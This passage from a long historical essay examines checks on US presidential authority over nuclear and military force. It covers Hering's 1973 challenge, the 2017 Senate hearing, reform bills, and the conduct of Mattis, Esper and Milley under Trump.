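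Hering read the letter aloud to Radiolab more than 40 years later. In it, he wrote that he feared he might one day launch missiles because of "an invalid, unlawful order", and he objected to placing blind faith in one man's judgment, which health, personality and politics could affect. Launch codes could confirm that an order came from the president, but not that it was lawful or that he was sane.

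The Air Force pulled Hering out of training about six days before graduation. His superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said that the answer was beyond his "need to know". Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) quotes an interview in which he replied that he did need to know "because I am a human being". At one point a military judge offered to tear up the question and forget it, but Hering still wanted an answer. He then asked for a different job. Instead the Air Force withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel, took him off flying duty, revoked his security clearance and, once he had exhausted his appeals, forced him to retire. He became a truck driver and later an addiction counselor.

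The Air Force was ending a major's career because he had asked who checked the president. His appeals took about two years, so they were probably still going on in July 1974, when Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, spoke to General Brown to arrange such a check privately.

The general who headed the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, gave a different account. In a statement that Radiolab found, he said Hering had repeatedly promised to turn his key but had added a condition each time, such as thinking the order legal or being convinced it was morally necessary. If this is right, Hering was claiming a personal veto over nuclear war, and the Air Force had good reason to remove him. Hering denied saying any of it. What he wrote in his letter gives him some support, because he said he would turn the key if ordered, though with "a conflict of conscience". The general said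 he had taken his version from the hearing record. In 2017, Wellerstein was still trying to get the Air Force's side of the case.

Sonya McMullen, a launch officer from 1997 to 2001, gave Radiolab the usual justification for this strictness. Deterrence works only if an enemy believes the United States will fire back, so there must be no doubt that the crews will obey. But that justification doesn't explain why the Air Force could not tell Hering whether a check existed higher up. There may have been little to tell him.

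### The Senate hearing of November 2017

In 2017 North Korea's missile program was advancing quickly, and President Trump threatened the country with "fire and fury". On November 14 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on whether anyone could stop a president from starting a nuclear war. Its chairman, Bob Corker, said no foreign affairs committee in either chamber had held a hearing on the subject for 41 years. Senator Chris Murphy said bluntly that the committee was meeting because members thought Trump unstable enough to order a strike wildly out of step with the national interest. The transcript appeared as the committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019).

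General Robert Kehler, who had led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, was the most important witness at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing. Senator Ben Cardin asked whether he would disobey the president if he judged that a nuclear first strike failed the legal test of proportionality. Kehler said yes. He testified that the law of war covers nuclear weapons like any others, and that it had been his job to clear up legal doubts for the crews, who cannot tell from inside a launch center whether a target is lawful. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon policy official, added that the system is meant to leave that decision to the four-star officers and the defense secretary rather than to a 23-year-old lieutenant, which was roughly the answer Hering had wanted in 1973.

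Kehler was much less sure how a refusal would end. Senator Ron Johnson asked about an order that had skipped the usual consultation. Kehler would not call it illegal for that reason alone, but he would have said that he had a question and was "not ready to proceed". When Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler admitted that he did not know exactly. McKeon later said that the president would probably tell the secretary of defense to order the commander to act and, if that failed, would replace one of the two. McKeon called this a real constitutional crisis, but the president could end it alone once he found a willing replacement.

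Neither Kehler nor McKeon could state the legal test. When Senator Todd Young asked whether an order had to be so disproportionate that no reasonable person could defend it, or whether some other standard applied, Kehler could not say, and McKeon knew of no strict standard because such questions seldom reach a court. Lawyers review the prepared strike options in advance. In written answers after the hearing, Kehler thought more legal discussion would be appropriate if the real situation turned out to be completely different from the one in the plan. Much of the legal review is therefore already done when a president picks a prepared option, even if his reason for picking it is terrible.

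Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke, said that if the military wakes the president to warn of an attack, the president decides within minutes and the system obeys. But if the president wakes the military because he is angry and wants something done, he needs many people to cooperate, and they would ask questions. This did not reassure Senator Ed Markey, because the president had hired most of those people.

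Four days later General John Hyten, who then held Kehler's old post, made his remarks about telling a president that an order was illegal and working out a legal alternative. He was speaking at a security conference in Halifax, Nova Scotia. Hyten described his role as giving advice and assumed the president would accept being told no, though many news reports presented his remarks as a promise to resist. The Congressional Research Service likewise thinks legal doubts are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

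William Perry, secretary of defense from 1994 to 1997, doubted there would even be a conversation. That spring he had told Radiolab that the president can call the nuclear command directly, and that its officers would launch without asking the secretary or the chairman. Both Perry and Kehler could be right, because Perry was describing the procedure and Kehler was describing what a commander of conscience would do. If so, the check depends on who is in command when the order comes.

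### Three designs for a formal check

Five days after the hearing, Betts and Waxman (2017) published a plan in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*. The plan grew out of a study group at Columbia University. At present, if a president ordered a nuclear strike on North Korea with no attack under way, Strategic Command would authenticate the order and carry it out unless somebody refused. Under the plan, it would also have to wait for the secretary of defense, or a designee, to certify that the order came from the president, and for the attorney general, or a designee, to certify that it was legal. Neither certification would be needed if an enemy was attacking.

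The secretary would certify only that the president had ordered the strike, even if he thought it insane. The attorney general would have something closer to a veto, but only on legal grounds, including the question of whether a president may start a nuclear war without Congress. An order that was lawful but reckless would pass both tests, so the plan as written does not address the fear people had about Nixon, that a president might be unfit. In practice, though, two senior officials would learn of the order before anyone acted on it, and a commander with doubts would have a lawful reason to wait.

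Betts and Waxman also meant to protect the president's authority. They thought that officers who disobeyed a launch order without clear legal backing would greatly damage civilian control, even if they prevented a disaster, so they wanted any refusal to have a legal basis. The certificates would also help protect against false orders from hackers or a deranged aide with access to the codes.

The president appoints both officials and can dismiss them, which weakens the check. A president could look for a more willing replacement, as Nixon did when Richardson refused him in 1973, but that would take time and people would notice. Bloomberg's editorial board revived the certification idea in The Japan Times in 2021, arguing that such a delay might allow time to invoke the 25th Amendment, which lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet suspend a president's powers.

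At the hearing, Senator Tom Udall had raised a stronger measure that would require a second signature, perhaps the vice president's, for any first strike. He pointed out that everyone else in the nuclear chain works under a two-person rule. Because the second official could refuse to sign for any reason, the measure would give that official a full veto. None of the three witnesses supported the proposal.

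Markey and Representative Ted Lieu wanted Congress to decide whether to launch a nuclear first strike. Their bill would forbid one unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized such a strike. The U.S. Senate's version, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would do this by barring federal spending on a first-use strike. It counts a strike as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that there has been a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies.

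Under this law, the commander who took the two o'clock call would only have to establish whether Congress had authorized the strike and whether the secretary and the chairman had confirmed a nuclear attack. If neither had happened, the order would be manifestly unlawful and he would have to refuse it. These factual questions are far easier to judge than proportionality. The sponsors evidently do not rely on the kind of refusal Kehler described, because the bill's findings treat a launch order as one that officers must carry out.

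The definition refers to a strike that has already happened, so on a strict reading the president could not fire while enemy missiles were still in the air, which is the situation sole authority was built for. He also could not use a nuclear weapon to destroy a nuclear missile on its launchpad, even with good intelligence that the enemy was about to fire it at an American city. McKeon, who otherwise firmly defended Congress's war powers, thought the Constitution lets a president pre-empt an attack that imminent.

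### Delay, deterrence and the commander in chief

Betts and Waxman answer the objection about delay by exempting cases of enemy attack. Cardin said at the hearing that a crisis with a small nuclear power, unlike a surprise Soviet attack, would probably leave time for consultation. The exemption is harder to apply when an attack is close but has not begun. McKeon said that imminence depends on the facts and lies on a continuum. Officials might therefore have to argue about whether the exemption applied while the threat was growing.

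The deterrence objection is harder to answer. All three witnesses agreed with Senator Marco Rubio that it helps if enemies are unsure when the United States would use nuclear weapons. Rubio cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which Saddam Hussein held back his chemical weapons, perhaps because he feared a nuclear reply. He also worried that allies who doubted American protection might build their own nuclear weapons. The objection is fairly weak against the certification plan because first use would remain possible at short notice. The Markey-Lieu bill would give up most of the ambiguity, since any enemy could find out whether Congress had voted.

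Ambiguity about first use also has risks. Senator Jeff Merkley recalled that in 1995 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, activated his nuclear briefcase after Norway launched a research rocket. If Russia were less afraid of an American first strike, it might be less likely to misread such an event. Feaver saw some value in this argument, but noted that even President Obama had declined to rule out first use.

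McKeon said that he had struggled to find a principled way to constrain the commander in chief within the executive branch. Certification faces this problem because it makes a president's command depend on his own subordinates. Betts and Waxman reply that the procedure ensures the proper execution of the president's orders, and that leaving legality to the attorney general spares Congress from defining when a president may act alone. The first reply supports the secretary's certificate but hardly the attorney general's, because withholding the latter could stop an order that the president plainly meant.

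The Markey-Lieu bill has a firmer basis in Congress's power to declare war. McKeon testified that a preventive war against North Korea would already need congressional approval. Feaver was less certain, because the Korean War ended only in an armistice and old United Nations resolutions might still supply some authority. McKeon also warned against rewriting the rules out of distrust of one president. Lieu's account to Radiolab is a good answer to this. He said that he and Markey introduced the bill before the 2016 election, when they expected Hillary Clinton to win.

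Feaver worried that people would find ways around controls that got in their way, perhaps without their superiors knowing. A reply to Betts and Waxman, *The Danger of Tampering with America’s Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), stresses that the existing system has helped to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because no president in that time is known to have ordered the sort of strike the proposals are meant to stop.

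Congress has enacted none of these proposals. Corker told reporters after the hearing that he did "not see a legislative solution today", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which also noted that the Markey-Lieu bill lacked the bipartisan support it needed. Whitlark, who opposes limits on the president's launch authority, counted 82 House cosponsors and 13 Senate cosponsors by 2019. The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in 2023 and in January 2025, when six other senators joined Markey, all Democrats or independents who caucus with them. Markey also drafted an amendment to add the limit to the Senate's annual defense bill. The Senate bill was still in committee in March 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2025), and the House bill had got no further by May. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

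### Mattis and the telephone call about Assad

These proposals all concern nuclear weapons, so none would have applied to the best-known report of an official setting aside a 2017 demand from Trump, which involved a conventional military operation.

In April 2017, the Syrian government killed dozens of people with nerve gas in the town of Khan Sheikhoun. According to Bob Woodward's book *Fear* (2018), Trump called his secretary of defense, James Mattis, and said he wanted Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, killed. Mattis said he would get right on it, then hung up and told an aide that they would not do that and would be "much more measured". The Pentagon prepared options for a conventional strike. Trump chose one, and Navy ships fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base the Syrian aircraft had used.

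If this is accurate, Mattis's response was an extreme form of slow-walking, because he replaced the demand with something milder while letting Trump think he had accepted it. The obvious lawful alternative was to tell Trump that killing a head of state raised a serious legal problem, since a standing executive order forbids assassination, and to ask whether he meant it. Trump may also have only been venting, as he is not known to have complained when the options he received were for limited strikes.

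Both men rejected the story when it came out in September 2018. Trump said nobody had even contemplated killing Assad. Mattis dismissed the book as fiction and denied making the contemptuous remarks about Trump that it attributed to him, but his statement did not specifically address the phone call. Nikki Haley, then ambassador to the United Nations, said she had taken part in the discussions about Syria and had never heard Trump talk of assassinating Assad. Woodward did not name his sources, so readers cannot tell whether the account came from someone who heard the call.

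Trump undercut his own denial two years later, when he told Fox News in September 2020 that he would rather have killed Assad and had been ready to do it, but that Mattis had opposed the idea. The two men therefore probably did discuss it. It is unclear whether Mattis misled him. If Mattis objected to Trump at the time, he was giving ordinary advice, but by 2020 Trump could also have learned of Mattis's reluctance from Woodward's book.

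## Secretary Esper and the use of active-duty troops at home, 2020

When Trump reportedly demanded Assad's death in 2017, Mattis quietly prepared something milder. Mark Esper, the next Senate-confirmed secretary of defense, faced a similar problem at home in June 2020, when Trump wanted active-duty soldiers on the streets of Washington. The evidence is much better for this case, because Esper and General Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered questions from Congress within weeks, and Esper later testified to a second House committee and published a memoir, *A Sacred Oath* (2022). Trump probably did press for the troops, but there is no good evidence that he formally ordered anyone to use them. Esper therefore advised against an order rather than disobeying one, though he was not fully open with Trump about some of what he did.

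### The Oval Office meeting of June 1

Protests spread across the country after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on May 25, 2020. Most were peaceful, but by May 31 there was violence in 34 major cities, according to Milley's testimony in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorities and Roles Related to Civilian Law Enforcement* (2021). By the next morning 29 states had called out the National Guard, part-time soldiers who usually serve under their governor. In Washington, rioters set several fires on the night of May 31, including one at St. John's Church, across Lafayette Park from the White House.

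On the morning of June 1, Trump met Esper, Milley, Attorney General William Barr and Vice President Mike Pence in the Oval Office. Esper described the meeting in the House January 6th Committee's *Interview of Mark Esper* (2022), after being warned that lying to Congress is a crime. He testified that Trump's "inclination" was to send up to 10,000 active-duty troops to quell the protests in the capital. Esper replied that the police should lead, with the Guard supporting them if needed. Barr and Milley agreed, and after several rounds of argument they persuaded Trump. Esper recalled that they also discussed the Insurrection Act, which Trump would have had to invoke to send active-duty forces into the city. Giving the president such advice is an ordinary duty of a secretary of defense.

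In CBS News' *Former defense secretary Mark Esper*, a *60 Minutes* interview from May 2022, Esper said that Trump ranted, swore, called the people in the room losers and then asked about the protesters, "Can't you just shoot them? Just shoot them in the legs or something." The Washington Examiner's *Trump blamed Esper for blocking use of Insurrection Act*, which quotes Esper's memoir, reports that Trump put the question to Milley. Esper thought Trump's tone was "almost technical", as if he wanted to know how soldiers would do it and had not considered whether they should.

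Trump also wanted to put Milley in charge of the response. Milley told him that the chairman is an adviser with no command authority, and Esper backed him up. Trump gave the job to Barr instead, and Esper left the room thinking they had settled the matter. On a conference call with governors immediately afterwards, Trump announced that he had just put Milley in charge.

### The National Guard as a substitute, and active-duty troops nearby

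On the same call, Esper and Milley urged governors to mobilize the Guard. A few days later, a senior administration official said in CBS News' *Trump demanded 10,000 active-duty troops deploy to streets* that they did this to satisfy Trump's demand. The official thought that without the Guard, there would have been active-duty troops all over the country. Eleven states sent about 3,800 Guard members to Washington to join up to 1,200 from the city's own Guard. Together they made up about half the number of soldiers Trump had reportedly wanted. The soldiers from other states remained under their governors' control, and Trump did not need the Insurrection Act to use any of them.

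One of Esper's arguments for the Guard was that it trains for civil unrest. Representative Andy Kim weakened that argument at the House Armed Services Committee's hearing in July by pointing out that only about 5 percent of the Guard members in Washington had been military police or security forces. Esper called this a fair point and said he had to use the units available. His stronger arguments were that Guard members often come from the communities they patrol and that they work under different legal authority.

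Esper also moved active-duty units close to the city. Defense One (2020) lists an infantry battalion from the 82nd Airborne Division's base at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, and military police from Fort Bragg and Fort Drum, New York. Good Morning America reported that they were to wait at Joint Base Andrews, just outside Washington. Esper also told the Old Guard, the Army's ceremonial regiment at Fort Myer, across the Potomac River, to prepare to deploy. Its commander had soldiers carry sheathed bayonets and a little ammunition in their pouches. Counts of the active-duty force range from 1,300 to 1,700. None of these troops entered the city to deal with the protests.

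Esper has explained this move in different ways. His spokesman called it "a prudent planning measure" at the time. In written answers to Congress that summer, Esper said he had wanted to give the president options in case the crisis grew worse, and Milley testified that he had recommended it. But according to CBS News, Esper wrote in his memoir that he brought up part of the 82nd Airborne to placate Trump. Both motives are possible, but if the second was the main one, Esper was managing the president by appearing to comply.

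Moving an infantry battalion from Fort Bragg to Andrews was also a gamble, because Trump could then have had soldiers on the streets much sooner. If the troops had stayed at Fort Bragg, an order to use them would have taken hours to carry out, and Esper could have spent those hours arguing against it.

### The walk to the church

Toward evening, Esper and Milley were driving to the FBI office where officials were coordinating the response when the White House called them back to brief Trump. The briefing never took place, and Trump gave a speech in the Rose Garden. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he threatened that day to send active-duty forces into states that did not call up enough of the Guard and "quickly solve the problem for them." Around the same time, the U.S. Park Police forced protesters out of Lafayette Park. Trump then walked across the park to St. John's Church, with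 Esper and Milley in the group behind him, and held up a Bible for the photographers. Esper joined him in front of the cameras. Milley was in combat fatigues, which he had put on for a long night at the command center.

Esper's accounts of the walk do not quite match. On June 2, according to The Hill, he said he had expected to talk to troops and look at a vandalized bathroom in the park. On June 3 he said he had known they were going to the church but not that Trump planned a photo opportunity. In 2022 he told CBS News that he had asked Trump where they were going, received no answer and realized on the way that "we'd been duped". He may have forgotten by then what he knew at the time, but the change is a reason to be cautious about other details that only he reports.

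### Esper's public dissent on June 3

On June 2 Esper sent a message to the whole Defense Department about its oath to the Constitution and its duty to stay out of politics. He decided that this was not enough, and the next morning he spoke from the Pentagon podium. He said that active-duty forces should enforce the law only as a last resort and in the most dire situations, that the country was not in such a situation, and that "I do not support invoking the Insurrection Act" (Rev, *Secretary of Defense Mark Esper Press Conference Transcript*, 2020). Trump could still have invoked the Act that afternoon, but he would have been acting against the public advice of his own secretary of defense.

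Esper and Milley then went to the White House, where, according to the passages in the Washington Examiner, Trump yelled that Esper had betrayed him and taken away his authority. Esper repeated that using the Act would make matters worse. Trump eventually said that he could no longer use it because of what Esper had done. Esper wrote that this "wasn't completely correct", but that he was glad Trump thought so and did not intend to correct him.

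This is one of the more doubtful things Esper did. A secretary of defense is supposed to advise the president accurately, but Esper thought Trump had misunderstood his own powers and let him leave the meeting without correcting him. Trump may have understood the law, however. Earlier in the argument he had said that the decision was his "prerogative" and "my call, not yours", so he may have meant only that Esper had made the Act politically impossible to use. Esper accepted in the CBS News interview that he might have done that.

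Mark Meadows, Trump's chief of staff, called Esper at home three times that night. He suggested that Esper retract his remarks in a letter, and on one call threatened to "trash" him in the press.

Esper had also begun sending the paratroopers home that morning, which would have removed the troops needed to carry out a sudden order. The Associated Press reported in Federal News Network's *Army* that Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy received the instruction shortly after 10 a.m. and learned a few hours later, after Esper's visit to the White House, that Esper had reversed it. McCarthy believed that the Pentagon wanted enough troops nearby in case of trouble. The senior official who spoke to CBS News likewise attributed the reversal to a large march expected that Saturday, not to Trump's anger. The timing makes this explanation hard to accept completely. After another quiet night, Esper again ordered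 the paratroopers home, and all the units from outside the area were back at their bases by June 9 at the latest.

### Whether Trump gave an order

Trump never invoked the Insurrection Act. In a June 10 letter to the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Esper and Milley also stated that the president "did not direct these forces to perform any missions" in the District of Columbia (Department of Defense, 2020). They had an interest in saying this, because saying otherwise would have meant admitting that they had ignored an order. But their critics and defenders broadly agree on the point, and so did Barr.

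Since a military order can take any form, an angry demand for 10,000 troops might count as one if the secretary understood it that way. Esper evidently did not, because he told CBS News that during the meeting he thought Trump was "finally" going to give a direct order, which implies that Trump had not yet given one. Even if the demand was an order, Trump had accepted the Guard by the end of the meeting, so Esper no longer had to carry it out.

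If Trump had insisted, Esper would have been in a weak legal position. His own department had acknowledged in its letter that a president can use active-duty troops under the Insurrection Act without a state's approval, and can also use them to protect federal functions, people and property. An order on either basis would probably not have looked manifestly unlawful, and Esper would have had to carry it out or leave. The Independent's *Trump was stopped from sending soldiers with 'rifles and bayonets'* describes a book in which the journalist Jonathan Karl wrote that Esper's opposition carried a "clear but unstated" message that he would resign first. But soldiers would have had good reason to refuse an order to shoot protesters in the legs if the protesters posed no threat to anyone.

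### How well the evidence supports Esper

Barr contradicted the story within a week. In a June 7 interview, printed in CBS News' *Transcript* (2020), he called it "completely false" that Trump had demanded 10,000 active-duty troops on the streets. He said everyone at the meeting had agreed that regular troops were a last resort and should be nearby in case they were needed. When pressed, he said that troops had been on standby and that he was denying a demand for them on the streets and in the capital. Barr also said he did not think Esper had opposed using the Insurrection Act, although Esper had opposed it on camera four days earlier. Barr seems to have been playing down a quarrel, so his denial deserves less weight.

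Alyssa Farah, a White House communications official who was at the meeting, also denied the story. She wrote on Twitter that Trump had clearly directed the Pentagon to send in the National Guard, not active-duty troops. Esper also says that Trump settled on the Guard, so the two may have been describing different moments in the same argument.

CBS News reported the figure of 10,000 troops in June 2020, so Esper did not invent it for his memoir two years later. But the report's unnamed official knew where Esper and Milley had been driving that afternoon and why Milley had changed his uniform, which suggests the official was close to them. If so, the report and the memoir may not be independent sources. The press stories of August 1974 have the same problem, since they turned out to come from Schlesinger.

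Trump's reported question about shooting protesters is harder to confirm. Trump called the story "a complete lie" and said that ten witnesses could support him. But Axios' *Scoop* notes that the reporter Michael Bender wrote in 2021 that Trump had repeatedly called, in heated Oval Office meetings, for law enforcement to shoot protesters. Esper also sent all or part of his manuscript to more than two dozen senior officers, officials and cabinet members. Six of them told CBS News that what they had read was accurate, but it is unclear whether any of the six had read this passage or heard the remark. The Pentagon's security review doesn't help confirm it, because the review's purpose was to find classified information. Trump probably did say something of the kind, but it is less certain whether he was proposing it or only venting, even from Esper's description of his tone.

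It is also uncertain how much Esper's resistance mattered. Barr and Milley also opposed using the troops, and the violence in Washington died down after June 1. Esper told Karl that without their efforts active-duty soldiers would have been on the streets with rifles and bayonets, but he is not a neutral judge.

### Precautions before the election, and dismissal

After June, Esper and Milley agreed on four things to prevent before the November election: strategic retreats, unnecessary wars, politicization of the military and misuse of the military. They called these the "Four No's", and Esper told CBS News that they measured White House proposals against them. Every few weeks, he said, someone there would suggest something like a strike on Iran, military action against Venezuela or a blockade of Cuba. He also said that Trump suggested firing missiles at drug cartels in Mexico and claimed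 that nobody would know who had done it. Trump declined to comment on that story. Esper argued against these ideas, and he says that another cabinet member later told him of overhearing the conversation about Mexico.

The list covered much more than illegal orders. A president may lawfully withdraw troops from a region even if his secretary of defense considers it a strategic retreat, and whether a war is necessary is largely a political judgment. The list was unobjectionable as a guide for advising the president, but Esper described the items on it as things "we had to prevent from happening", which comes closer to a private veto over policy. He has not said what he would have done if Trump had ordered one of them anyway.

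Esper wanted to keep the military from acting against Americans on election day and in the days before and after it, and his main precaution was to stay in his job. That summer, Representatives Elissa Slotkin and Mikie Sherrill asked him in writing whether he would refuse an order to send active-duty troops to polling places and whether he would support a peaceful transfer of power. He replied in one sentence that the military would continue to act in accordance with the Constitution and the law. This avoided a fight with Trump but gave Congress no commitment to hold him to.

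Trump dismissed Esper on November 9, six days after the election. Meadows told him by phone that he had not supported the president enough and was not sufficiently loyal, and Esper answered that his oath was to the Constitution. Karl reports that John McEntee, the White House personnel director, had recommended the dismissal because Esper had not supported using troops against protesters. Esper was out of office for the last ten weeks of Trump's term, when Milley took the best-known of his own precautions.

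### Criticisms of Esper and his answers

The Intercept's *Mark Esper Waited Two Years to Tell Us* argues that voters needed to know before the election that the president had asked about shooting protesters. Esper had a clear opportunity to tell Congress at the hearing on July 9, 2020, when the committee's chairman, Adam Smith, asked what the Pentagon and the White House had said to each other about Trump's threat to use active-duty troops. Esper did not mention the demand or the remark about shooting, and he later wrote that it would be inappropriate to discuss his advice to the president. When Representative Mike Rogers asked whether Congress should change the Insurrection Act, Esper said nothing had happened that struck him as a compelling reason to do so.

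That answer is hard to reconcile with Esper's memoir, which describes how he watched a president come close to using the Act to put paratroopers on the streets of the capital. He left Congress, the only body that could narrow the law, with the impression that there was no problem.

Esper defends his silence by saying that Trump would have fired him for speaking out and replaced him with a loyalist. This reasonably explains his silence until November 9, but after that date he had no job to protect. In Task & Purpose's *Trump's former Defense Secretary Mark Esper explains why he didn't quit*, he said that the election was over, that he saw no use in speaking, and that he had not foreseen the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. He also said that agreements with the Defense Department limited what he could disclose. The department reviewed his manuscript from May 2021 to January 2022, and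 he sued over the review. The review explains some of the delay in publishing the book, but not the months before it began.

Trump's supporters have the opposite complaint, that an appointed official thwarted an elected president. Esper told CBS News that he "never disobeyed a direct order" and that he was fortunate Trump seldom gave one. This answers the complaint for most of what he did in June, because he argued with Trump to his face, offered him the Guard and dissented in public, and Trump could have overruled or fired him at any point. The answer is weaker for the Four No's and for the troops Esper moved to placate Trump, because Trump could not overrule a purpose he had not been told about. Esper told Task & Purpose that he had seen unpredictability and a lack of principle in Trump, but not the incapacity that the 25th Amendment requires.

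Others think Esper made matters worse. He stood beside Trump at the church, and on the call with governors he spoke of dominating the "battle space". Two days later he said he would not use the phrase again. Trump mocked him as "Yesper". In *A Sacred Oath*, a review of the memoir for a National Defense University journal, Lynch (2022) argues that Esper had far more power than he used, and compares his resistance to throwing thumbtacks in front of an armored bus. Friends close to the White House had told Esper that Trump would not fire him before the election, yet he never openly threatened to resign.

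Esper replies that "you only get to resign once", that his resignation would have been in the news for a day or two, and that a loyalist would then have run the Pentagon through the election. Colin Powell, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was among those who advised him to stay. Lynch is right that Trump had the most to lose from a resignation in the summer of 2020, so privately threatening to resign would have been worth trying. But Esper would have had to be willing to go through with it, and if Trump had accepted his resignation, Esper would have had no further influence over what the troops did in November.

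## General Milley's calls and precautions, October 2020 to January 2021

After Esper's dismissal, General Milley served the last ten weeks of Trump's term under an acting secretary of defense, Christopher Miller. Political Wire's *Inside the War Between Trump and His Generals* (2022), which quotes a book by Susan Glasser and Peter Baker, reports that Milley had drafted a resignation letter in June 2020 but never sent it. He told his staff that he would "fight from the inside", even if it led to a court-martial.

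Much of what people believe about Milley's conduct after that comes from *Peril* (2021), by the Washington Post journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. The book describes secret calls to a Chinese general and a meeting at which Milley had officers promise to involve him before any nuclear launch. A third episode, an irregular order to leave Afghanistan, attracted less attention.

These episodes have little in common, though they are often told as one story about a general who took control away from a president. The calls to China did not delay any order, because Trump had not given one. In November, Milley and Miller openly questioned a signed order, and the White House dropped it. Only the nuclear meeting may have been informal screening, depending on what the officers there agreed to do.

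### The two calls to General Li

In the autumn of 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese officials feared a surprise attack by the United States. The danger was that China might strike first. In a memorandum to Congress, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, Milley wrote that Chinese scholars had voiced alarm in August that the Trump administration would provoke a conflict to win the election. By mid-October, he wrote, the Chinese military was accusing the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea, and foreign media soon claimed that all five of China's regional commands were on high alert. One source in Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis* attributed the Chinese fears to bad intelligence and "wag the dog" conspiracy thinking.

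Esper responded first. According to Axios, he had his policy office send the Chinese a back-channel message that the United States did not want a military confrontation, and he delayed a long-planned exercise in Asia until after the election. On October 22 he told Milley to call General Li Zuocheng, Milley's Chinese counterpart. Milley and Li spoke on October 30, four days before the election.

Milley could reach Li only over a dedicated video link, and his staff needed days or weeks to arrange a call through the American embassy in Beijing. Before each call, they checked his aims with the secretary's China office and shared briefing papers with other departments. The October call was his third with Li in eleven months. Milley testified in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021) that eight people sat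 in on it and that he reported on it within 30 minutes of hanging up.

All of this makes "secret" a poor description of the calls. Seligman and Lippman (2021) report in *Claims that top US general Mark Milley made 'secret' calls* that two people familiar with the discussions called the book's claims greatly exaggerated. According to Milley's timeline, a Chinese military spokesperson publicly acknowledged the rumors on October 29 and said that Esper had assured Beijing the United States had no plans to start a crisis. The substance of Milley's message was therefore public a day before he delivered it.

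The second call took place on January 8, 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, but it was arranged before the attack. The Chinese asked on December 31 for a call on January 8 or 15, and on January 4 the two sides settled on the earlier date. Press reports quoted in a letter from House Republicans (Office of Rep. Donalds, 2021) said the call's purpose was to address Chinese fears about the attack. That cannot have been the original reason, though the attack may well have changed what the two generals discussed.

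Milley told the Senate that the Chinese had requested the January call. This is true but incomplete, because his own timeline shows that he had wanted another call for two months before they asked. He told his staff on November 1 to arrange one before November 20, and they tried again on December 22. There was nothing strange about this, since he and Li had agreed in 2019 to speak every quarter.

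Eleven people attended the call. Milley testified that soon afterwards he personally told Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Mark Meadows, Trump's chief of staff, about it, and then briefed Miller. According to a headline in Greenberg and Jacobson's list of sources, Miller told Fox News in September 2021 that he "did not" authorize the calls and that Milley should resign. The two accounts may be compatible, because Miller was not yet acting secretary in October, and Milley says he coordinated the January call with Miller's staff, not that Miller approved it. On December 14 Miller did approve a general framework for contacts with China that gave priority to talks by the chairman, and in January his China office reviewed Milley's talking points.

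Trump complained that Milley "never told me about calls being made to China" (Baldor and Burns, 2021, *Gen. Milley explains his calls with China over concerns about President Trump*). He is probably right about the October call. Axios could not establish whether anyone at the Pentagon had told Trump or the White House about the messages to China, and neither Milley's timeline nor his opening testimony mentions anyone doing so.

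This is the weakest part of Milley's case, because he was telling a foreign general what Trump intended. He testified that he was certain Trump did not intend to attack, and Trump said he "never even thought" of attacking China, according to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021). So the message was accurate, but someone should have told the president that his officials were sending it. That duty fell mainly on Esper, who ordered the call, sent the back-channel message and postponed the exercise.

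### The disputed promise of a warning

The most damaging claim in *Peril*, as quoted in the House Republicans' letter, is that Milley told Li in the October call, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Taken literally, this was a promise by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to reveal an American attack to its target. The Washington Times (2021) called this highly unlikely, given the secrecy surrounding military operations.

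Representative Vicky Hartzler asked Milley about his conversation with Li at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives on September 29, 2021. Milley answered that he had told Li there would be no war. He said he had explained that tensions would build up before any war and that senior officials on both sides would be calling each other. He recalled saying, "I will probably give you a call," but also telling Li that the United States was not going to attack. Hartzler said that this alone was reason for him to resign. Milley then said he would never tip off an enemy about a real plan and that the conversation with Li had a different context.

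A source familiar with Milley's conversations gave Axios a third version, in which Milley said something like "We'll both know if we're going to war" and told Li there was no reason to strike first.

In all three versions, Li would know of an attack beforehand. In *Peril* this is a commitment, while in the other two it supports an argument that great powers do not go to war without visible warning. Milley's version fits the purpose of the call better, and he gave it in public knowing that eight people had heard what he said. The remark was still careless, because Li had no way of knowing how seriously to take it and only the president could decide to warn an adversary of an attack. A transcript would probably show which version is accurate, but Task & Purpose's *Milley defends call to ‘very nervous’ Chinese officials* reported that the Defense Department had not committed to releasing one.

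Sources disagree about which call included Milley's assurance that "the American government is stable." Greenberg and Jacobson place it in the January call, while Fox News places it in the first call.

James Joyner, a professor at Marine Corps University, told Greenberg and Jacobson that reassuring Li on the record, in a room full of officials, would be "not only acceptable but sound". He thought it would be "highly inappropriate" if Milley had said he would refuse an order from Trump to attack, but no published version of the call includes such a statement. A sincere promise to warn Li would have been much worse than anything Schlesinger or Esper did, because a president can still insist on an order that an official has held up, while warning the enemy endangers the troops carrying it out.

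### The withdrawal order of November 11

Trump had long wanted to leave Afghanistan. His administration's agreement with the Taliban in February 2020 committed the United States to withdraw by May 2021, and in October he wrote on Twitter that the remaining troops should be home by Christmas. Esper submitted a memorandum on November 9, the day Trump fired him, recommending that about 2,500 to 4,500 troops stay until the Taliban met more of its conditions.

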